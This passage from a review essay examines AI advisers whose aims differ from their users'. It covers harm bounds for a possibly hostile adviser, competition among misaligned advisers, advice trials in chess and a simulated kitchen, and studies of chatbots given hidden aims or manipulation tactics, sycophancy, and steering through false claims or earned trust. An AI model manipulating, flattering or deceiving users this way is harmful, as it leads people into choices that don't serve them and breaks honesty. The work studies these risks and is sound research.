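The doctor can instead limit the damage by choosing what to tell the AI. Suppose the new fact singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI can then get at most that share of patients treated. It can't make a case for treating the larger group, because at least half of that group would have to need treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients.

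| Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Going from none to just under 20% adds as much to the possible loss as to the possible gain. Going from there to 40% adds 0.2 to the possible gain and 0.4 to the possible loss. If the doctor treats the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is hostile, the best choice is 40% when that probability is below a third, just under 20% when it is between a third and a half, and no new information when it is above a half.

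If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the middle option no longer applies, and the doctor should either trust the AI fully or not use it at all, with the switch between the two at a half. The doctor can still set a firm limit on harm. For example, when 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can only separate out 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to be treated unnecessarily.

These results rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that the doctor believes any report that fits the records, though a wary doctor might discount a surprising one or test it on a few patients first. The second is that the new fact could turn out to predict the need for treatment perfectly, because the results cover only the best and worst cases. Most facts about patients are much less predictive, so both the gain and the loss would usually be smaller.

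### Using several misaligned advisers

A user who can't find a trustworthy adviser might do better consulting several untrustworthy ones than relying on one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours treatments that help the patient, but also favours its sponsor's drug.

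Suppose drug A is worth 0.7 to the patient and drug B is worth 0.5, and each model adds a bonus of 0.3 for its sponsor's drug. Company B's model then prefers drug B, which it scores at 0.8, to drug A, at 0.7. But the two models' scores average 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. Each average is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, so the bonuses cancel out. If the doctor were about to prescribe drug B, company A would gain by having its model explain why A is better.

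Collina and colleagues turn this into a general condition. The user's utility function has to be close to some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions, give or take a constant. If the gap is never more than ε, they prove that she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose one company replaced its model with a perfectly helpful one. The user would learn her best action and take it, whichever company had made the switch.
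2. At a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its model alone. Each company therefore likes the present outcome at least as much as the one in which the user takes her best action.
3. The same must then be true of any weighted average of the companies' preferences.
4. One such average is within ε of the user's own preferences, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off than she would be with the helpful model.

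The user doesn't have to know the weights, but she must know how each model behaves and make the best use of all of them. An aligned adviser must also be able to tell her enough to identify her best action. Collina and colleagues relax these requirements in two ways. In the first, the user chooses by the softmax rule, as De Peuter and Kaski's travellers do, and still comes close to the aligned result if a helpful adviser could teach her roughly what each action is worth. In the second, she tries every model and then uses only the one that served her best. This requires fewer assumptions about what the user and the models know, but she must be able to tell during the trial how well each model is serving her.

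Competition can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. If every company profits when patients take some drug rather than none, any weighted average of their models' preferences will favour drugs too. If all the advisers were hostile, no average of their preferences would be close to the user's. The proof also assumes that companies act separately, so the guarantee could fail if they made binding deals with each other.

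To test whether the condition is plausible, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one set of instructions, which stood in for a person's values. They then had it judge the same scenarios under up to 100 rewordings of those instructions, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the rewordings' judgements came much closer to the original judgements than any single rewording did. They found the same with average film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. When they simulated the case in which the user picks one model, she always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

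The experiments show that a suitable average often exists, but not that companies would compete in the way the proof requires. Rewordings of one set of instructions also err in different directions almost by design, whereas real AI companies train on similar data and may all gain from keeping users talking longer.

### What the user has to know

These models disagree about how dangerous a misaligned adviser is, mainly because they assume different things about the user and the adviser.

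| | Can the user judge the options herself? | Adviser | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel and Crawford | No, but she knows the bias | Strategic | She discounts what it tells her |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, with some mistakes | Different, not strategic | She picks from the list |
| Fudenberg and Liang | Only by checking reports against past records | Helpful or hostile | She restricts what it can single out |
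| Collina and colleagues | No, but she knows how each adviser behaves | Several, all strategic | The advisers compete |

The assistant that overrated the gallery was wrong about the traveller's own tastes, on which she is the expert. It also had no hidden aim, unlike some chatbots that experimenters have tested. Advice is safest when both conditions hold. But the same assistant also tells her things she can't judge, such as how long the old town deserves or whether the lighthouse is open today. If it favours the gallery for reasons of its own, it can get her to choose the gallery by falsely telling her that the lighthouse is closed, without having to persuade her that she likes art.

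## Trials with people in chess, a simulated kitchen and warehouses

An adviser with no hidden aim can still fail to help if the user can't do much with its advice. Researchers have studied this with people playing chess, running a simulated kitchen, stocking shops and packing boxes. In every study, the assistant had the right idea of what the user wanted, such as to win the game, finish the orders quickly or earn more. The studies therefore test how useful advice is, but not whether it protects anyone from a misaligned assistant. They also test some of the models' assumptions, such as that people refuse bad advice more often than good advice.

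### A chess move for the player who has to finish the game

A chess engine picks the move that is best if perfect play follows. That works when the engine plays on, but an ordinary player may not find the perfect moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine's move wins if the player then finds five exact moves in a row and loses if she misses any. If she finds each one 80% of the time, she wins about 33% of the time. If a quieter move would let her win 60% of the time, it is the better recommendation for her.

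Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turned this idea into a rule. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Write V(*s*) for the average result from position *s* if a player of a given strength finishes the game by herself. The assistant then chooses the move *a* that maximises

Q(*s*, *a*) = immediate reward + V(*s′*),

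where *s′* is the position after the move. The gain from stepping in is Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), and the assistant steps in where this gain is largest. An engine uses the same formula, but its V assumes perfect play.

If the assistant may step in only once per game, no other rule does better on average, because the player makes all the later moves herself. If it steps in repeatedly, V is slightly wrong because it leaves out the help she will get later. Narayanan and colleagues use the rule anyway as an approximation.

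To estimate V, they needed a model of how people play. They started with a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero and trained it further on 256 million positions from fast games on the website Lichess. The players' ratings were spread evenly from 400, a beginner, to 2800, among the strongest on the site. Given a position and a player's rating, the network predicts how likely the player is to make each possible move and what result to expect.

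They first tested single moves in simulation, using 500,000 positions from real games. From each position, the model played out 64 games after the human's move, 64 after the move chosen by the engine Stockfish and 64 after the move chosen by the new rule. For players rated 800, the new rule's win rate was over 2% better than Stockfish's. For players rated 2400, who can follow up an engine's move much better, the difference was about 0.3%. The same model chose the new rule's moves and played out the games, so the simulated people behave as the assistant predicts, which is also a weakness of De Peuter and Kaski's trip-planning experiment.

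In simulations of whole games, the new rule did better than Stockfish when the assistant rarely stepped in, but worse when the assistant stepped in often. For players rated 800, the new rule stayed ahead even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it stayed ahead only when the assistant made up to about one move in twenty. An assistant that makes most of the moves can carry out its own plans, so it has less need to allow for the human's mistakes.

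The assistant also stepped in at different moments for weak and strong players. With players rated 800, it was especially likely to step in when the opponent's king was exposed. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that weaker players can build an attack but need help to deliver checkmate.

### Twenty players who couldn't refuse

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players from local chess clubs. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulation would have taken tens of thousands of games with real people, so they used 100 positions in which the model predicted that the new rule would beat both Stockfish and an ordinary human move by at least 20%. Each player finished 30 games, ten after each kind of move, against a computer opponent that imitated a human of similar strength.

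Among players rated below 2000, the new rule's moves led to significantly better results than either alternative, with differences greater than 35% at the lowest level. Among the seven players rated above 2000, the new rule's moves did no better than Stockfish's.

The model had predicted a gap of at least 20% at every level. Narayanan and colleagues think it may underestimate how well strong players use an engine's moves and overestimate how well weak players do. They also picked the positions with the largest predicted gains, which will include some where the prediction is too high, and this could explain part of the shortfall at the top. Because these positions are unusual, the 35% doesn't measure the benefit of such advice in a typical game.

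None of the players could refuse a recommended move, because they first saw the board after it had been made and played on from there. In the formal model, the assistant also overrides the player and makes the move itself. By the test used for the traveller's bookings, this automates a single move.

The trial is still good evidence that real people can have the same problem as the traveller in the walk to the lighthouse, where the right first step led her to a place where she needed help and often ignored it. The weaker chess players had this problem with Stockfish's moves. But the trial can't show how many would have accepted the new rule's move if they had been free to choose, or whether they would have refused a bad one.

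### How to get a tip out of a cooking game

Players could ignore the advice in a larger experiment. In Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, each person managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Someone has to chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The three virtual workers take different numbers of steps for each task, which players discover only by assigning it:

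| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The hard part is deciding whether to give a free worker a job he does badly or leave him idle until a more suitable job comes up. The best possible time is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best possible time rises to 34 steps.

The assistant gives the player one short rule as a tip instead of recommending every move. To find the rule, Bastani and colleagues recorded 183 people playing the normal version without advice and 172 playing the harder one. They also trained a neural network to play well and used it to estimate Q*, the value of each action if perfect play follows. A program then tested a list of possible rules on the recorded games. Wherever a rule applied, the program replaced the player's action with the one the rule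 recommended, then added up the Q* values of the resulting actions. The rule with the highest total became the tip.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted to help the weakest players, so the program learned from the slowest quarter, but data from all players produced the same tips. The program dropped rules that rarely applied and rules that contradicted the trained network more than half the time. It also merged related rules, so that "the server cooks this burger" and "the server cooks that burger" became "server should cook twice".

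This method uses Q*, the value of an action for someone who plays perfectly afterwards. The chess rule was designed to avoid assuming perfect play. The method also assumes that following a tip hardly changes which situations the player gets into. Bastani and colleagues report that these situations didn't shift much in practice.

### What the tips were worth

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited new players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each player to one of four groups. The first group got no tip for the version being tested, and the second got the program's tip. The third got the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list as the best advice for newcomers. The fourth got a tip from a simpler program, which looked for actions that the best strategy takes often but people don't, without accounting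 for how much each action matters.

The table shows the average number of steps in the final round, from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. Fewer steps are better.

| Source of the tip | Tip with a chef | Steps | Tip without a chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | | 23.86 | | 37.82 |
| Main program | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
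| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Simpler program | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

The main program's tip did significantly better than all three alternatives in both versions. It closed about a fifth of the gap between players without a tip and perfect play, a gain of less than one step per round. It had a larger effect on how many people found the best strategy. With a chef, 35% of players who got the tip played the final round perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without a chef, 19% did, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

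The analysis covers 1,317 of the 2,025 people who started the normal version and 1,011 of the 1,965 who started the harder one. Bastani and colleagues excluded people for reasons they had set out in advance, such as failing an attention check or taking more than 45 steps to finish a round. A good tip might help some slow players stay under the step limit, which would change who was counted. The groups may therefore be a little less comparable than they were at the start.

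In the harder version, the simpler program's tip was to have the sous-chef plate twice. This is part of the best strategy, but players who got the tip finished about half a step later than players with no tip, probably because they didn't know how to arrange the rest of the work around it. Plating comes last, and the bottleneck was cooking, which the main program's tip addressed. With the server cooking two burgers, the sous-chef had time to plate later on, and many players worked that out themselves. They also learned, without being told, to have the server chop once, which is another part of the best strategy.

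### Which tips people followed

In the kitchen without a chef, more players followed the earlier players' tip than the main program's. The earlier players wrongly advised having the server cook once, when he should cook twice. Their tip sounded more sensible because the server cooks very slowly, and players had just spent two rounds learning to keep him from cooking. The tip mostly recommended what people would have done anyway, since players who got no tip had the server cook once about as often as those who were told to.

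Players followed the main program's tip and the simpler program's tip at similar rates, although only one of them helped. So letting players refuse advice did little to separate useful tips from useless ones in this game. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated users could see, with some error, which of two actions was better for them, but the kitchen players had to judge a rule whose benefit appeared many steps later. They seem to have judged it by how reasonable it sounded.

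They did get better at this with practice, and the share who followed the main program's tip more than doubled over the four rounds without a chef. One player wrote that the tip had seemed wrong because the server was slow, but after running into trouble they tried it and "came out ahead". Another tried it in two rounds, did badly in both and gave up on it. A player loses little by testing a tip like this because the same kitchen comes back every round, but the traveller has only one afternoon in the harbour city.

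Telling players that the tip came from an AI made no clear difference in a pilot study with 90 people.

In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues tried to get people to follow the tip more often. For the first two rounds without a chef, one group got the maximum bonus if the server cooked twice, however long the round took. A second group read that most of the best players had used the tip, and a third got both the bonus and the message. In the final round, after the bonuses ended, the first group followed the tip 18% more than players who got only the tip, and finished 0.4 steps sooner. The group with both followed it 13% more and finished at practically the same time. The message alone raised compliance by 8% and had no clear effect on speed.

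These results complicate Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's conclusion that increasing adherence is always worthwhile. In their model, the assistant has a recommendation for every situation, but the kitchen players had only one sentence of advice and had to work out everything else themselves. Someone who follows the advice only because she is paid to may not know what to do next.

### Advice that is slightly wrong but easier to accept

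An assistant can also adapt its advice to what people will accept. Elmalech and colleagues tested this in *When Suboptimal Rules* with 300 people and two puzzles in which the right answer seems wrong to most of them. Each puzzle is a single decision that people repeated with different numbers, so one step doesn't lead to the next.

In the first puzzle, the participant makes an offer for a company. It is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and *x* times as much to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he sells if the offer is higher. Take *x* = 1.6 and an offer of 60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth less than 60 to him, so the companies she gets are worth 30 to him on average and 48 to her. She has paid 60. In general, an offer of *O* earns

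*O*² × (*x* − 2) / 200

on average. She should therefore offer nothing if *x* is below 2 and 100 if it is above 2. This is hard to believe at 1.6, since the company is always worth more to her than to its owner. Without advice, 36% of participants offered 60 or more, which loses at least 7.2 on average.

An exact adviser recommended the best offer, while a softer adviser recommended something closer to what people expect, such as about 11 instead of 0 when *x* is 1.6. By the formula, offering 11 loses only about 0.2 compared with the best offer. When the best offer was 0, 35% of the offers from people with the exact adviser were within 10 of it, compared with 40% for the softer adviser. When the best offer was 100, the shares were about 43% for the exact adviser and 64% for the softer one. People with the softer adviser also earned significantly more.

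For two values of *x*, both advisers recommended the same offer, and people still followed the softer adviser more. Elmalech and colleagues think its earlier suggestions had earned it more trust. If so, people trusted an adviser more because it had agreed with their mistakes. An assistant with a wrong goal could win trust the same way and later use it to get people to follow a suggestion that matters.

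The second puzzle asked for the chance that at least two students in a class share a birthday. In a class of 38 it is 86%, which surprises most people. Depending on the size of the class, 28% to 38% of those who got the right answer from the adviser still gave an answer more than 20 percentage points away from it. When the adviser deliberately gave a lower figure, 16% to 32% were that far from the right answer. People ended up closer to the truth on average, but the adviser had intentionally told them something false. Recommending a cautious offer is easier to defend than giving a false answer to a factual question, because the participant can know that she is getting a compromise.

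### When overriding the machine helps

People in real businesses can have better reasons for refusing advice than disbelief. Merchants at a car parts retailer overrode 71.24% of a data-driven tool's recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

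That average combines two opposite effects. Merchants lowered profitability when they overrode the tool on mature or declining products, and raised it on products whose sales were still growing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet attribute the difference to how much data the tool had to learn from. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant's knowledge of it adds more. A retailer could let merchants override the tool on growing products and ask them for a reason on the others.

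Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to make the results worse when the AI was better. Decisions suffered more than tasks such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

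The chess and kitchen trials only compare people who had help with people who had none or had different help. Advice would look poor in both trials if it were compared with letting the machine act. Stockfish would beat every player in the chess trial, and a program that follows the best strategy for the kitchen needs 20 steps, while people with the best tip needed 23. If the goal is known and the machine is better at reaching it, letting the machine act gives the highest score, so the reason for leaving the decision to a person must be something the score doesn't measure.

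The merchants' difficulty may also persist, because people don't always find out whether they were right to refuse advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker, such as a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy, learns the truth only if she acts. Even if she reasons perfectly from what she sees, she may never learn how good the machine is and may overrule it indefinitely. The kitchen players had an advantage because they saw their time after every round.

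In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program recommended a box size for each order but did not account for goods that fold or compress. Workers could see this and sometimes overrode the program by using a smaller box, which was an improvement. At other times they used a larger one. Sun and colleagues, whose 2022 study Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise, suspected that the larger boxes saved the workers effort at the company's expense.

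Sun and colleagues then changed the recommendations for orders where they expected a worker to refuse more than half the time. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The company gained, but workers may refuse less often either because the program now accounts better for the goods, such as a coat that folds, or because it now offers the roomier boxes they prefer, which the company may not want.

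## Whether people reject bad advice from chatbots

Unlike the programs that advised merchants and warehouse workers, a chatbot can answer objections, choose its words and keep talking when someone rejects its advice. Several research teams have recently given chatbots an aim that conflicts with the user's and left the final choice to the user. Their trials test whether people refuse advice that doesn't serve them. AI-Advised Decision-making assumed in its simulations that people would.

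### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people each work through three short situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems. In one purchase situation, an invented shopper with a fixed budget wants a fitness tracker. Of the four options, one suits her, one is suspiciously cheap and has few or no reviews, one exceeds her budget, and one looks cheap but needs a costly subscription. The emotional situations, such as a conflict with a close friend, had one constructive response and three harmful ones (withdrawing, venting and self-blame). Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

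All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral one was instructed to serve the user. Another had a hidden aim of scoring points, with 100 for getting the participant to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often participants changed their minds after the conversation.

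| Chatbot | Purchases: to a harmful option | Purchases: to the best option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract puts the first figure at 35.8% instead of 28.3%. The hidden aim made harmful moves at least 23 percentage points more common either way.)

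The list of tactics made almost no difference to these results, but it made the chatbot's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase situations, 29% of participants who talked to the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the chatbot with only the hidden aim. Most participants who talked to either chatbot found it helpful.

These figures probably overstate how easily people give in when the choice has real consequences. Participants were choosing for an invented person and lost nothing by choosing badly. The figures also include people who already preferred a harmful option and switched to another one. On the other hand, the shopper's budget was written down, so participants could have checked the advice against it.

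Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for a much larger set of trials with its Gemini 3 Pro model (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Two groups talked with a chatbot about a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements. One group's chatbot had a hidden position to argue for and was told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other group's chatbot also had a hidden position but was told not to deceive anyone or make up facts. For comparison, a third group read cards that also favoured one side.

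On policy and investments, both chatbots influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, including changing people's opinions and getting them to act on them. On supplements, only the manipulative chatbot changed more minds than the cards, and the other chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison. How much a chatbot can steer people therefore depends on the subject and the audience, and a single trial is a poor guide to other settings.

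None of the positions in these trials was clearly wrong, since a reasonable person might prefer either fund. The trials show that a chatbot's arguments can persuade people, but not whether those people would have rejected bad advice.

### A fund that is worse in every market

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice in which one option is worse whatever happens. An investor pays the same amount *x* into an index fund every period and chooses between two providers whose funds follow the same index. Each provider takes a fixed fee β from every payment and a share α of the final value. The investor ends up with

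(*x* − β) × (1 − α) × market growth.

Market growth is the same for both providers, so it can't affect which is better. In an invented example, provider A takes 1 from each payment and 10% at the end, while provider B takes 5 and 7%. For payments of 100, A leaves 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 and B leaves 95 × 0.93 = 88.35, each multiplied by the same growth, so A is better however the market performs. For payments of 200, B is better. Anyone with a calculator can work this out, but the two fees look like a trade-off, and many people would have trouble seeing which provider is cheaper.

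The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, promoted a provider chosen at random. The share of investors who chose the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted that provider, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

The chatbot would have to promote the right provider about 55% of the time to do no harm on average. That threshold would have been lower if these investors had been good at telling good advice from bad, because the good advice would have helped much more than the bad advice hurt. In the earlier example with three actions, advice had to be right only 19% of the time, compared with 53% for automation. The freedom to refuse protected these investors far less than it protected the simulated user. However, the two tasks are too different for a close comparison, and bad advice can do more damage when more people would have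 chosen well on their own.

The chatbot also misled people more than human advisers did. It lowered the share of good choices by 13.6 percentage points more than human advisers who earned a commission for promoting the worse provider. Participants who reported working as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but still misled people less.

### When the user is the expert

An investor may follow bad advice about fees because she can't judge it. The traveller with the gallery ticket was supposed to be safer, because the assistant's mistake was about her own tastes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a similar situation in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and promoted these in different ways.

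| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

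Participants named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that really were promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Five leading models from different companies served as the chatbot, and they did about equally well.

Readers know their own taste in books, yet about three in five took a book picked at random for promotion. They don't seem to have been unhappy with it, since everyone could exchange their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it, between 30% and 39%, didn't differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

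One explanation is that a large catalogue contains many books that would suit a reader about equally well, so steering her from one to another does her little harm. Another is that the conversation made the sponsored book more appealing. The dollar test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the trial bears differently on the two advantages that De Peuter and Kaski claim for advice. The readers may have lost little by following the chatbot, so refusing its advice would seldom have prevented much harm. But they had less control than they thought, because a different random draw would have left many of them with a different book.

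### Advice about one's own life

People also follow chatbots' advice when nobody is watching. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

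Participants didn't become more selective when more was at stake. They followed more than 60% of the advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% of people who described their problem as very severe followed the advice they received. This fits poorly with the user models in the off-switch game and AI-Advised Decision-making, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, though following advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and this advice was mostly harmless. A filter replaced the messages that looked dangerous, about 0.09% of the total, before anyone saw them.

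People may have good reasons to follow advice from chatbots. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to Reddit users who wanted more self-discipline. The participants ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones, without being told which replies came from AI.

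The advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial had no measurable benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies, so the advice itself may not be the cause. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. These findings all rely on participants' own accounts of what they had done.

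*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of repeated use, which a single conversation can't show. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Repeated use affected how close participants felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information, and the summaries and the profile had different effects.

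So an assistant may gain a user's trust over time without knowing much about her, and she may then check its advice less, as with approval prompts in coding tools.

### Flattery

Kumar and colleagues describe how training can lead an assistant to tell people what they want to hear, even if it has no hidden aim. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and train it to produce answers that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy.

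Cheng and colleagues found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people online did. According to Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, follow-up experiments showed that sycophantic advice can make people less willing to act for others' benefit, for instance during a conflict. This may also harm people who never talked to the chatbot. A user who was in the wrong in an argument with a friend may be pleased to hear that she was right, and see no reason to reject advice not to apologise.

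It is less clear whether flattery makes people follow advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, an overall measure of sycophancy was unrelated to how often people followed the chatbot's advice. When the researchers broke this measure into parts, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. This is only weak evidence, because the analysis was unplanned and people who are more open to advice may also invite more flattery.

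Flattery can mislead an assistant that learns from its user's choices, just as approvals given when tired can. If the traveller accepts the gallery suggestion because the message praised her eye for art, the assistant may conclude that she wanted to see the gallery, when her choice shows only that she likes compliments.

### Agreeing with the advice and agreeing with the reasons

A recommendation and the reasons for it can match a user's values separately. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which matters more to people. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. Three chatbots replied to each. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, they argued as follows:

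| Chatbot | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reason | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation |
| Shares only the reason | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about such a dilemma, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their preferred decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time and the one that shared only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that starts from what they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. Some participants may have already wanted to stay at home, in which case the chatbot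 that seemed to disagree with them actually agreed.

The participants then imagined using the same three chatbots for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. This time they could reject all three, and they did so in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise them, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. They also no longer preferred the chatbot that shared only their reasons.

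That is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to remain advisers, although the tasks were hypothetical and people often give up more control in practice than they say they would. The first result is more worrying when it comes to steering. If people like to consult an adviser that argues from their values towards a different conclusion, an adviser with the wrong goal can use those values to make its case. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether participants would have followed the advice.

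In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad, according to a summary by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues. This is the best support in these trials for the idea that users filter the advice they get, but it only shows that they reject bad arguments. They may still accept a bad recommendation that comes with a good argument, and language models are very good at producing arguments.

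### How an assistant learns to steer

Return to the traveller whose assistant values the gallery at 8 points instead of 4. If she refuses it, she visits the museum and the lighthouse, worth 6 in total by both measures. If she accepts it with probability *p*, then

assistant's score = 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 2*p*

value to her = 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 2*p*.

Anything that makes her more likely to accept raises the assistant's score and lowers the value to her by the same amount. If the assistant has the wrong figure for the gallery and chooses the message with the highest score, it will manipulate her even if nobody programmed it to.

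An accurate user model makes this worse. Suppose that half of all travellers accept the gallery 60% of the time when told that tickets are nearly sold out, but only 20% of the time when told that people like them loved it. For the other half, the figures are reversed. An assistant that can't tell the two groups apart persuades 40% of travellers with either message, and travellers average 5.2 points. An assistant that can tell them apart persuades 60%, and the average falls to 4.8. If the assistant had valued the gallery correctly, it would have had no reason to suggest it.

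An assistant rewarded for having its suggestions accepted can give bad advice even if it understands her tastes. Its score is *p*, so it does best by suggesting whatever she is most likely to accept, whether or not it improves her day.

De Peuter and Kaski point out that an assistant can allow for biases that make a user follow bad advice, as long as its user model includes them. An assistant with the right goal can then avoid suggestions that the user would wrongly accept, but one with the wrong goal can use the same knowledge to choose bad suggestions that will work. De Peuter and Kaski also suggest that later assistants might add information designed to convince the user, such as a picture of the result. This would give a misaligned assistant more ways to steer the user.

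The trials give only modest support to the worry about accurate user models. When Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot personal information about participants, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues describe one study in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive, and another in which personalising political arguments had only a small effect. An assistant with months of a user's conversations might be more persuasive. For now, chatbots seem able to steer people quite well with arguments that would work on almost anyone.

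### Whether having to persuade makes an assistant understandable

These trials are also relevant to De Peuter and Kaski's claim that having to convince the user makes an assistant understandable. If they are right, a user who has heard a chatbot argue for its advice should be better able to tell what it is trying to achieve, or at least whether the advice is right.

The book trial supports the first part a little. Participants were more likely to notice bias in a chatbot that tried to persuade them than in one that just listed the sponsored books first. Most of those who noticed it in the persuasive chatbot could name a book it had promoted. But only 22% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, while 61% chose a sponsored book.

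The second part holds up less well. In the fund experiment, the chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, including references to the providers' fees. An investor needs to understand the fees to choose well, but an adviser could discuss them and still lead her to the wrong provider. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the chatbot's higher ratings accounted for a good part of its advantage over the human advisers. The ratings didn't measure how much the investor understood.

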